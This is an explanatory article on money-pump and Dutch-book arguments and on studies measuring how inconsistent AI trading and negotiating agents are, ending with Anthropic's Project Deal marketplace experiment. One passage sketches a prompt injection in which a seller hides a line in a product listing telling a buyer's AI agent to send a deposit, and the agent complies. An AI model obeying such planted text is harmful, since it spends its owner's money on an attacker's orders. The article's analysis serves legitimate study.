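# Exploitation among AI agents that trade and negotiate, and what it means for money-pump arguments

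## What is a money pump, and what must an exploiter have to run one?

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent given its preferences, that leaves the agent worse off than if it had refused them all. Philosophers and economists use the idea to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational, because an agent with them will, in the right circumstances, pay for something it could have kept for free. The exploiter is whoever offers the trades and keeps the gain.

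In the philosophical literature the exploiter is usually imaginary. Since 2024, however, researchers have put AI agents (language models that make offers and payments for a person or firm) into simulated marketplaces, auctions and negotiations, and in some of these experiments agents lost money to other agents. Whether such losses have anything to do with money pumps depends on easily overlooked details of the argument, above all what the exploiter knows and how often the exploiter can trade with the same agent again.

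### Preferences, cycles and expected utility

An agent prefers A to B when it ranks A above B and would pick A if it could have either. Its preferences form a cycle when it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ordinary ways of comparing things can produce such cycles. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in those pairs she prefers less sugar to keep her intake down. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Majority voting can also give a group cyclic preferences. If a third of the members rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds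 prefer C to A.

The standard theory of consistent preference is expected utility theory. It deals in prospects, a prospect being a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent conforms to the theory if someone could assign a number, a utility, to every outcome so that the agent always ranks prospects by their probability-weighted sum:

EU(X) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + … 

If three outcomes have utilities 10, 6 and 0, a coin flip between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent should prefer getting the middle outcome for certain. No utilities can represent cyclic preferences, because they would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes A's utility greater than itself.

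Four axioms are enough to derive expected utility theory, at least where prospects have finitely many outcomes. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or to be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into each of two prospects doesn't change their ranking. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse than B. Gustafsson constructs money pumps against agents who violate completeness, transitivity or independence. For continuity he finds only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small chance of the worst outcome.

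An agent is incoherent if it breaks these axioms or the axioms of probability. The counterpart of a money pump for probabilities is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own stated probabilities but together lose it money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an agent that believes both a statement and its negation to degree 0.51. The agent will pay $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if the statement is true, and $0.51 for a bet that returns $1 if it is false. A bookmaker who sells it both bets takes in $1.02 and pays out exactly $1. If the two probabilities add up to less than one, the bookmaker buys the bets instead of selling them. The entry also gives the general theorem that any betting odds that violate the probability axioms allow some set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Researchers can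 measure whether language models hold such probabilities.

### The dean's three contracts

Gustafsson opens with an example that goes back to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. A dean offers a candidate three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B because the extra $500 doesn't make up for the lower prestige, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 does outweigh the loss of prestige. She starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each exchange.

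| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (full professor, $5,000) | C (assistant, $6,000) | $20 |
| 2 | C (assistant, $6,000) | B (associate, $5,500) | $40 |
| 3 | B (associate, $5,500) | A (full professor, $5,000) | $60 |

She leaves each exchange with a contract she prefers to the one she gave up. After three exchanges she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and because her preferences have not changed, the dean can repeat the same trades.

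A general dislike of fees does not protect her. Gustafsson argues that if she prefers C to A, she must prefer it by some margin, so she would make some payment, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. The fee can be money or anything else she would rather keep. Most later versions of the pump charge only once, because a single payment for something she could have had for nothing is enough to make the philosophical point.

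### A victim who looks ahead

The candidate in this story treats every offer as if it were the last. If she knew the dean's plan, she could use backward induction by working out what she would do at the final offer, treating that choice as fixed, and reasoning back to the first offer.

At the final offer she would hold B, and the dean would propose A for another $20. She would accept, since she prefers A to B even with the fee. At the offer before it, she holds C and can swap it for B. She knows she would then trade B for A, so she is choosing between C with $20 spent and A with $60 spent. She prefers C, so she would refuse. At the opening offer, she therefore ends up with C for $20 if she accepts and keeps A if she declines. She prefers C, so she pays once and stops. She has made an ordinary purchase, spending $20 on a contract she wanted more than the one she had.

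For some years this escape persuaded many philosophers that pumps work only on the short-sighted. But it depends on the dean giving up after one refusal. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), made the dean persistent. There are now three meetings, and if the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next meeting. At the last meeting she accepts whatever he offers, because no more trades can follow. At the second meeting she knows this, and sees that refusing would only reduce the total number of trades by one. The same holds at the first meeting. If she accepts there, she will make three trades and end with A less $60; if she refuses, she will make two and end with B less $40. She prefers A less $60, so she makes all three trades even though she foresees the result.

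The weak spot in this reasoning is that she must predict what she would do after a refusal that is irrational by that same reasoning. Someone who has just acted irrationally may have little reason to trust that she will act rationally at the next meeting, and without that trust the induction cannot start. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed an "upfront" money pump that avoids this problem. With the dean's contracts, it works as follows.

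The candidate holds A. The dean first proposes that she pay him $20 to keep it, after which he will make no more offers. If she declines, he will offer to exchange A for B. If she declines that too, he will offer to exchange A for C. The offers end once she accepts one, and if she declines all three, she keeps A and pays nothing.

At the last offer she would take C, which she prefers to A. So at the middle offer she is in effect choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the start, then, she is choosing between A less $20 and B, and she prefers A less $20. She pays the dean $20 to keep A, which she already had. She could have kept it for free by refusing every offer, but she foresees that she would accept C at the last one.

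Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the game, so she never has to rely on her own rationality after an irrational move. Suppose it were rational to decline the opening offer. She would then reach the middle offer still trusting herself to choose rationally. If it were rational to decline that too, she would reach the last offer with the same trust and take C. But she prefers B to C, so declining the middle offer would not be rational, and she would take B instead. Since she prefers A less $20 to B, declining the opening offer is not rational either.

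An exploiter can extract as much money as he likes if the victim's cyclic preferences hold despite a one-cent difference in price, however much the options already cost her. In that case, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can extend the chain of offers until she pays over $1,000,000 at the first one. The exploiter needs about a hundred million further offers in reserve but never has to make any of them. This is logically possible, but a real victim would have to believe that he would make those offers.

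In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty answers the foresight objection with dominance reasoning (choosing what does better however things turn out) instead of backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz did not find that approach quite satisfactory. The upfront pump remains the simplest scheme that works against an agent who looks ahead.

### What the exploiter may know

In all these refinements, the exploiter must not know anything relevant that the victim does not. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz explain that losing to someone with more information is no sign of irrationality. A buyer who pays full price for a forged painting, for example, has consistent preferences but a false belief. Rabinowicz concludes that if the exploiter is following a plan, the victim must know the plan. The standard pump works by surprise, so it came to look unconvincing, and much effort went into pumps that work on a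 victim with full foreknowledge.

The rule concerns the offers and the goods. The dean also knows the candidate's preferences, but this gives him no advantage because she knows them too. In Gustafsson's version of the story, "a little birdie" told him her preferences, and it doesn't matter how he came to know them.

### A test of rationality, or a prediction

People use money-pump arguments for two different purposes, and the exploiter's place in them is not the same.

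Gustafsson uses the argument as a test of rationality. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free, and that a combination of preferences is irrational if there is even one possible situation in which it would force an agent to be irrational. Because whether someone is rational should not depend on whom she happens to meet, he treats the likelihood of ever meeting a dean like this one as irrelevant. He says that he does not aim to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. The size of the loss does not matter to him either, since losing a cent would show irrationality as well as losing a million dollars.

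This use of the argument is still open to dispute. Rabinowicz, who invented the persistent pump, thinks it shows that cyclic preferences are exploitable but denies that this alone makes them irrational. He draws an analogy with a woman who has good reason to expect that someone may make her unduly sceptical of a claim H. There is a one-in-five chance that she will come to give H a probability of one half, and she now thinks that H would still be 75% likely if that happened. A bookmaker sells her a bet for 1 that pays 5 if her opinion shifts. He also sells her a bet for 15 that pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if her opinion does not shift. If it does shift, he buys the second bet back for 10, which by then seems fair to her. If her opinion does not shift, she loses 1. If it does, she gains 4 on the first bet and loses 5 on the second. She loses 1 either way, although she was sensible to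 distrust her future opinion. Rabinowicz accepts that the analogy can be resisted, because a person with cyclic preferences does not expect them to deteriorate.

His other comparison is with a married couple who share their assets. Of three goods x, y and z, the wife likes y best and z least, while her husband would rather have z than y. An exploiter charges her to swap x for y, charges him to swap y for z, and charges her again to swap z for x. The household loses money even though neither spouse has cyclic preferences. A firm that lets several AI agents spend from one account could be in the same position, even if each agent's preferences were consistent.

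An agent who plans to refuse every offer and sticks to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice, cannot be pumped. Gustafsson replies that if she sticks to the plan while preferring at that moment to depart from it, she chooses irrationally. If she instead changes her preferences so as to follow the plan, she has given up the preferences under attack, which he counts as a victory for money-pump arguments.

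The reply succeeds, if it does, only as part of a test of rationality. Someone who wants to predict what will happen to real agents is asking who will lose money and to whom, and an agent can avoid losses by stubbornly refusing trades as well as by having consistent preferences. The prediction matters because of a further claim that losses to exploiters will change which agents people use or how the agents behave. This tendency is exploitation pressure, and whether it would push agents towards coherence is an empirical question. The pressure can arise only if a real exploiter makes the offers.

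The equal-information rule keeps the test of rationality fair, but a real exploiter has no reason to follow it. The exploiter will use whatever it knows that the victim does not, so the loss will be very weak evidence about the victim's preferences.

### What a real exploiter needs

The following checklist is this reference's own analysis. It collects what the philosophical argument stipulates and a real exploiter would have to obtain.

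1. A stable inconsistency. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume that the victim's preferences stay the same throughout, so that a candidate who has just swapped A for C still prefers B to C. In the LessWrong forum post *a confusion about preference orderings* there is a further assumption, that past trades do not influence what the agent wants now. An agent whose choices flip at random may pay a pointless fee from time to time, but nobody can plan a sequence of trades around it.

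2. A way to find it. The exploiter needs to know which options form the cycle, and in which direction it runs. Without a little birdie he has to learn this by asking or by making trial offers, and some of those will cost him something.

3. A motive. Gustafsson considers an objection, which he credits to Etchart, that most people are themselves inconsistent and would not do to others what they would not like to suffer. He answers that there remain exploiters who are consistent, or who do not live by the golden rule. That is enough to make exploitation possible. It is not enough to make it common.

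4. Repeated access. The standard pump takes three trades, and Rabinowicz's version takes an exploiter who comes back after a refusal. The upfront pump needs only one completed trade, but the victim must believe that the other offers will follow. Strictly, the trades need not all be with one party. Three dealers who each sold one step would drain the candidate just as surely, each keeping $20, and none of them would have to know that there was a cycle.

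5. A gain above cost. The dean can issue contracts at no expense to himself. Most exploiters would have to own the goods and be willing to part with them, and this rules out some pumps that look threatening on paper. Take an agent that can neither rank an apple against an orange nor call itself indifferent. It might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for a slightly worse apple, but it might equally stop at the orange, and the exploiter has then given up an orange for an apple. Gustafsson calls such schemes implausible as exploitation for that reason. Competition cuts into the gain as well. He maintains, against Etchart again, that rivalry among exploiters would reduce each one's profit while the victims went on losing their money. That is too quick if the rivals compete by lowering the fee, because the victim's loss on each round then shrinks too.

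6. A victim who does not walk away. Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open, and not on those already passed up. A second forum post, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, contains the objection that this leaves the agent with no memory. That overstates it, since the principle lets the agent remember its past trades and denies only that they bear on what it is rational to do now. For a real exploiter, though, the worry is serious. An AI agent with a log of its trades and a fixed rule against buying back what it has just sold would defeat the dean while keeping every one of its cyclic preferences. So would an owner who noticed three $20 charges and switched the agent off.

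The upfront pump relaxes the fourth requirement but makes the last one harder to meet, because a victim that knows the whole scheme has good reason to leave.

### Three ways to lose money

AI agents in trading experiments incur several kinds of losses, and an agent's final balance alone isn't enough to distinguish them. For example, an agent might be buying a used laptop for its owner.

An agent may be money-pumped because its own preferences are inconsistent. For example, an agent trading for its owner might prefer laptop X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Starting with X, it pays $20 to swap for Z, another $20 to swap Z for Y, and another $20 to swap Y for X. It followed its preferences at every step, but its owner has the same laptop and $60 less than if it had refused every offer.

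An agent may get a poor share of the surplus from a trade. A buyer's reservation price is the most it would pay, and a seller's is the least it would accept. If these are $500 and $300, the surplus is the $200 gap between them, and any price in between divides it. If the seller's agent talks the price up to $480, the buyer gets $20 of the surplus and the seller gets $180. The buyer's agent bargained worse than the seller's, but its preferences may be flawless. Its owner has reason to be annoyed, but is still $20 better off than with no deal.

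An agent's counterpart, the agent on the other side of the trade, may also deceive or hijack it. For example, the seller falsely claims that the battery is new. Or the seller hides a line in the product listing that instructs any AI agent reading it to send a deposit at once, and the buyer's agent obeys. The hidden line is a prompt injection, text planted in what an agent reads that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. A deceived agent acts on a false belief, while a hijacked agent is not acting on its owner's preferences at all.

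The money-pump argument covers only losses that an agent suffers through its own inconsistency. An agent that accepts a poor share of the surplus has not been money-pumped, because it is no worse off than if it had refused. Deception doesn't count either, because it breaks the rule that both sides must have equal information. Prompt injection breaks the same rule, since the agent does not know that the seller planted the text.

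Some losses are harder to classify. An agent that agrees to pay $530 when its limit is $500 has done worse than if it had made no deal, perhaps despite knowing all the facts. It may have made an arithmetic error or yielded to insistent wording, or its limit may never have reflected a settled preference. None of these alone is a money pump. To show that a money pump was involved, a researcher would have to offer the agent the relevant choices in pairs, more than once and away from the counterpart, and find that its preferences form a cycle.

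## Are today's AI agents inconsistent enough to be exploited?

Researchers have found many inconsistencies in the probabilities that language models state and in the choices they make between investments, goods and moral wrongs. But rewording the question often changes the inconsistency, which may help or hinder an exploiter, depending on who words the offers.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

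Andrews and Sarkar (2026) made the most thorough measurement in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They had fifteen models give probability forecasts of share prices, then calculated the profit a bettor could have guaranteed if the forecasts had been betting odds.

Each question gave a model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share, divided by their standard deviation. The model had to state the probability that the next day's return, on the same scale, would land in a given range. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 split the possible returns into four ranges. Andrews and Sarkar asked about every combination of these ranges except the empty one and the one that covers everything, which makes 14 events. They did this for 100 stock-days (one share on one date) between August and December 2025. They asked each question in a fresh session, so the model could not see its other answers. This imitates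 a deployed system that receives related questions from separate users.

To turn the answers into money, take a bet on event i with stake bᵢ. It costs bᵢ·pᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's stated probability, and pays bᵢ if the event happens. A negative stake means that the bettor sells the bet instead of buying it. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it does not. The bettor's profit in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events, and she looks for the stakes that make her worst outcome as good as possible:

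L = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. L is the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. Without the limit on total stakes, a bettor with any Dutch book could increase the guaranteed profit indefinitely by scaling up every stake. For that reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which also searches for Dutch books in models' probabilities, treats a Dutch book as something that either exists or doesn't.

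Andrews and Sarkar work through one especially incoherent set of answers. The stated probability was 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 for a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for a return between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a unit on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in all, and sells a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722, which leaves her 0.0111 ahead. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the bets she bought pays the third of a unit she owes on the bet she sold. If it lands anywhere else, none of the bets pay out, so she keeps the 0.0111 either way.

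L also measures how far the answers are from coherence. Changing each probability by at most L is enough to make them coherent, and no smaller limit would work. Here, raising the two smaller probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the largest by the same amount makes the sum correct.

Of the fifteen models, GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, offered bettors the lowest average profit, 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, while rounding could produce at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 offered the highest average profit, 0.199. For comparison, a bettor would make 0.2 against a model that gave both an event and its opposite a probability of 70%. The other thirteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in between.

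Accuracy varied much less. Andrews and Sarkar scored it by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and the models' scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who was certain that every share would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent and still make useless predictions.

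### Linked questions and stray remarks

Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. In one comparison, Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events at eight and changed only how they were logically related. A linked set included the probability that share A would land in a given range and the four probabilities that A would land there while share B landed in each of its own ranges. Those four must add up to the first. A dispersed set spread the same number of joint events over different ranges, so no group of them had to add up exactly to another probability. The guaranteed profit was 0.00097 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed ones, and 0.0021 higher when the links were between two days instead of two shares. These differences are small, though the second is as large as GPT-OSS-120B's average in the basic test.

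The wording around the question mattered more. Andrews and Sarkar inserted short notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark about having had coffee that morning or about a phone battery at 70%. Most of these notes increased incoherence, and the worst increased it about tenfold. In one of the two most damaging, the person admitted not knowing the answer but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. That could easily pull every separate answer towards 70%, and an event and its opposite cannot both be 70% likely. Some information that looked useful also reduced coherence: naming the company did so somewhat, and adding a news headline did so much more. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, but telling the model to count them itself and then apply judgement made them considerably less coherent.

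When all 14 events appeared in a single question, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence fell to about what rounding would produce. So a bettor who had to show the model all her bets before it set its prices could win almost nothing. The profits in the basic test depend on the separate sessions. A real bettor could recreate these by opening a new conversation for each bet, if the agent's owner allowed it and gave the agent no record shared across conversations.

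Andrews and Sarkar call their profits a measure of incoherence, not a financial return, because nobody could trade on the forecasts. No adversary took part either. They calculated the bettor's profits afterwards from recorded answers, with all 14 probabilities available. They ran the wording experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, and the whole study is about stock returns, so it provides little evidence of how coherent the same models are when they price used furniture or freight.

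### One fact, two prices

A model can also give different probabilities for the same event when asked in different ways. *From Prompts to Posteriors* lists extensionality as a requirement, meaning that a probability should depend on the event and not on how it is described. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, tested this on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Within a single question format, the probabilities were close to coherent. But a trader who could bet across formats, or on a statement and its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. The worst case was the 7-billion-parameter model on facts it was unsure of.

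Dragonevskiy also offers a reason to expect this from the way models learn. Suppose a body of training text has two authors with recognisable styles, one of whom always asserts a claim while the other always denies it. A model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a high probability in the first author's style and a low one in the second's. If those probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, a trader can sell the claim to the model at 0.65 in one style, buy it back at 0.35 in the other, and keep 0.30 whether or not the claim is true. The model hasn't made a mistake about its training text, where style was evidence about the author. But when someone asks a deployed model a question, they can choose any style, so the style is no evidence about the answer. He proves that more data of this kind would not close the gap.

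It is unclear how much of the 0.15 comes from this mechanism, and the proof assumes a highly simplified pair of authors. The work is also a single-author preprint. It does identify who would gain, which is whoever can choose how the question is asked.

### Choices between investments

A money pump exploits preferences, so probabilities matter to it only indirectly. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested preferences directly. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. For example, a model might choose between a 5% return with 10% risk and a 12% return with 20% risk. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

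Some of their tests concern the economic content of the menu. They check whether a model prefers a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk (dominance) and whether its preferences are transitive. All twelve models passed the dominance test every time. On transitivity, the share of consistent triples ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for several others, and eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95.

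The remaining tests concern features of the menu that should not affect the model's choice. In one, both options were the same portfolio, so a model with no preference for either letter should have chosen A and B equally often. In another, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two and checked whether the odds of choosing one of the original portfolios over the other changed. Economists call the requirement that these odds stay the same the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

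| Model | Transitivity | Identical options treated alike | Unmoved by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

A score of 1 is perfect in every column. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 in the last column would mean the useless third option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about fifteen. When the options are identical, a score near zero means the model almost always picked the same letter.

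Buchanan and Foster raise the danger of money pumps, but their results suggest little opportunity for exploitation. Preference cycles were rare, and the models favoured a particular letter only when the options were identical or nearly so, where this costs the owner nothing. Adding a worse third option changes the strength of a preference, but could reverse it only where the model was already almost indifferent. An exploiter might add this decoy to sell the model one portfolio and remove it to sell the other back, but the fee would have to be smaller than the margin by which the model preferred either portfolio.

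However, Buchanan and Foster presented each menu in both orders and averaged the two results before testing for cycles. Averaging is the right way to find out what a model prefers regardless of order, but an exploiter will use whichever order suits him.

Economists also test consistency with shopping baskets. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and loaves $2, and an agent spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. Each day, the agent could have bought the other day's basket for $8 but chose not to. No single ranking of baskets can explain both choices if the agent always prefers more food. If the prices kept alternating, a dealer could buy each basket on the day it cost $8 and sell it to the agent for $10 the next day, gaining $4 on every $20 the agent spent. Economists have based measures called money-pump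 indices on this idea.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) surveys the tests that apply this method to language models. In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 by Chen and colleagues, ignoring comparisons decided by less than about 0.3% of the budget was enough, on average, to remove the violations, whereas the shopper above would need 20%. The model was more consistent than human subjects had been in similar experiments. But the tests used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, which gave the model few chances to reveal inconsistencies. Andrews also cites work from 2025 in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. An agent that trades for a firm will usually have such a role.

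### One ranking or several

Portfolios are easy to rank because a model has only two numbers to weigh. The results are more contested when the options have no common scale. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, then fitted a utility function to each model. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the fitted utilities were highly coherent, and more so in larger models, but the method treated any remaining inconsistency as random variation. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same kind of procedure on seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4% average accuracy, and the models passed the paper's checks for transitivity. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which had models choose between real tasks, also found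 more coherence in more capable models.

This is respectable evidence that the models have something like a ranking. It doesn't rule out a money pump, which needs only one cycle. There are more than 20 million ways to pick three outcomes from 500. If one triple in ten thousand formed a stable cycle, a model would have about 2,000 of them and still look orderly in any test of average fit. An exploiter would still have to find a cycle among things that people actually trade.

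Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle in which it prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. For each pairing of a statement with an unrelated one, a model passed if it never chose a better version of the statement less often than a worse one.

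| GPT-5.4 version | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Even the best version failed a quarter of the time, and the largest did worse than the middle one, which goes against the claim that coherence rises with scale. But the test is strict, as its designers acknowledge. A model that chose a statement 18 times out of 20, then 17 times after the statement was improved, would fail even though it still usually chose that statement over its rival. An exploiter gets a usable cycle only if the model goes from choosing the statement more than half the time to choosing it less than half the time. The failure rates are therefore an upper limit on how often cycles occur, and probably well above the true figure.

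The order of the options caused the most inconsistency in a test of moral choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) showed five models pairs of short stories about wrongdoing and asked which act was worse. Each model judged six groups of stories in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices. In 36 sets, the model's majority choices fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets met a stricter standard, which required the model to give at least 90% probability to the choice that matched the ranking in every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Swapping which story came first changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group, it nearly reversed Grok's ranking of seven kinds of wrong.

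They then averaged each model's probabilities over all the groups and both orders, as researchers commonly do. This gave four of the five models a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For the models they could check, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate ones. Averaging over the two orders may also have hidden cycles in the portfolio results that a single order would show. Judging moral stories is very different from trading, though, and there is no reason to think that models would be as erratic about prices.

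Much of this evidence concerns models that answer immediately. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, and Buchanan and Foster effectively did the same by accepting only a one-letter answer. An agent that works through its options first is likely to be more consistent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 versions, and Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found the same when they tested several families of models on the four axioms of expected utility theory. In their view, models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements and should not be used in economic settings. But reasoning does not remove all inconsistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Paleka and colleagues that found substantial violations in the forecasts of models that reasoned at length.

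### Habits, noise and wording

A model's inconsistent answers are easier to exploit if it gives them repeatedly. Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of them. Averaging the five answers before computing the exploiter's profit lowered it only slightly, because there was so little randomness to remove. With the wording fixed, this model's incoherence is repeatable, so an exploiter could plan around it.

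Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found something similar for sums of money, which are closer to what a trading agent handles. They described a customer to six models and asked for the most that customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also described two offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. If the answers reflect a single set of dollar values, that price change should follow from the maximum prices. They repeated each question to separate error that averages out over many calls from disagreement that doesn't. The remaining disagreement was large, especially between the two kinds of question.

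In a hypothetical case, an agent will pay up to $170 for room Y and $200 for room X, but once it has Y it will pay $50 to change to X. A seller who sells it Y for $170 and then offers the exchange for $50 collects $220 for a room the agent would have refused at $201. The agent's room limits and its exchange price are both stable, so the seller can repeat the sale with the next customer's agent.

However, the habit may change with the wording of the prompt. A stray remark about a phone battery changed how incoherent GPT-OSS-120B was, and swapping the order of two stories changed moral rankings. Tak and colleagues found that asking a model to show even mild fear stopped it from gambling altogether. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject, and are not evidence of a stable utility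 function.

Such instability would defeat an exploiter who had no control over the agent's situation. It is less of an obstacle to a counterpart that writes its own offers, since it can choose the order, the format and the small talk. A counterpart that knows which model the agent runs on may also be able to test thousands of questions on that model in private and keep the wording that works best. These tests will not exactly reproduce the agent's behavior, because the agent also has its owner's instructions and a record of its own dealings, and either could change its answers.

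An agent's access to its earlier trades could matter most. Nearly all these experiments put each question to a model with no memory of the others, whereas an agent facing a money pump in a single conversation can see all its earlier trades. GPT-OSS-120B gave almost perfectly coherent answers when it could see all the events at once. These measurements can't show whether an agent would become equally consistent if it received the offers one at a time, with money already spent.

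### Pumps on paper

The obvious way to test whether today's AI agents can be exploited would be to run a money pump on one. Judging by its title, the nearest attempt is a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper on Dutch books and money pumps in language models. According to Andrews, they observed that incoherent probabilities and intransitive rankings leave models directly open to exploitation, and that it is possible to construct bets or trades that exploit them. Constructing a money pump from a model's answers is still not the same as running one on an agent.

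Dragonevskiy comes closer to having a live exploiter. In one of his experiments, a small network learned to put together profitable sets of bets against a model's probabilities without being told where to look, so spotting an inconsistency doesn't require a researcher with a linear program. But this was a training exercise in which the network traded against probabilities he had read off the model. No money changed hands, and the model had no chance to turn down a bet.

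Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an adversary led a language-model agent through a full cycle of trades and kept the proceeds. Such an experiment would not be hard to set up. It would need an agent with a budget, a few goods that the agent had already ranked in a cycle in separate trials, and a counterpart that charged a small fee for each exchange. Researchers would have to run it once with the trading log visible to the agent and once without. In the run with the log, they would also have to count how many rounds passed before the agent stopped paying.

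## What happens when a stronger AI agent bargains with a weaker one?

Researchers have not yet led an AI agent through a full cycle of trades, but they have often made agents of unequal ability haggle over a price. The weaker agent usually gets less of the surplus but still gains from the trade. Some agents, however, accepted deals they should have refused.

### Opus against Haiku, with real goods

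The most lifelike experiment is *Project Deal* (2026), run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. In December 2025, Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents used these interviews as instructions and then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without human approval. Afterwards the employees exchanged the goods in person.

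Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus runs, and they did not learn which run counted until they had answered a survey. The agents in that run made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

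Because the mixed runs assigned models at random, differences between Opus and Haiku are unlikely to come from the people they represented. Participants with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than those with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice over the four runs. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so each difference was about an eighth of the mean price. In one case, the same buyer got the same broken folding bike for $38 from a Haiku agent and for $65 from an Opus agent.

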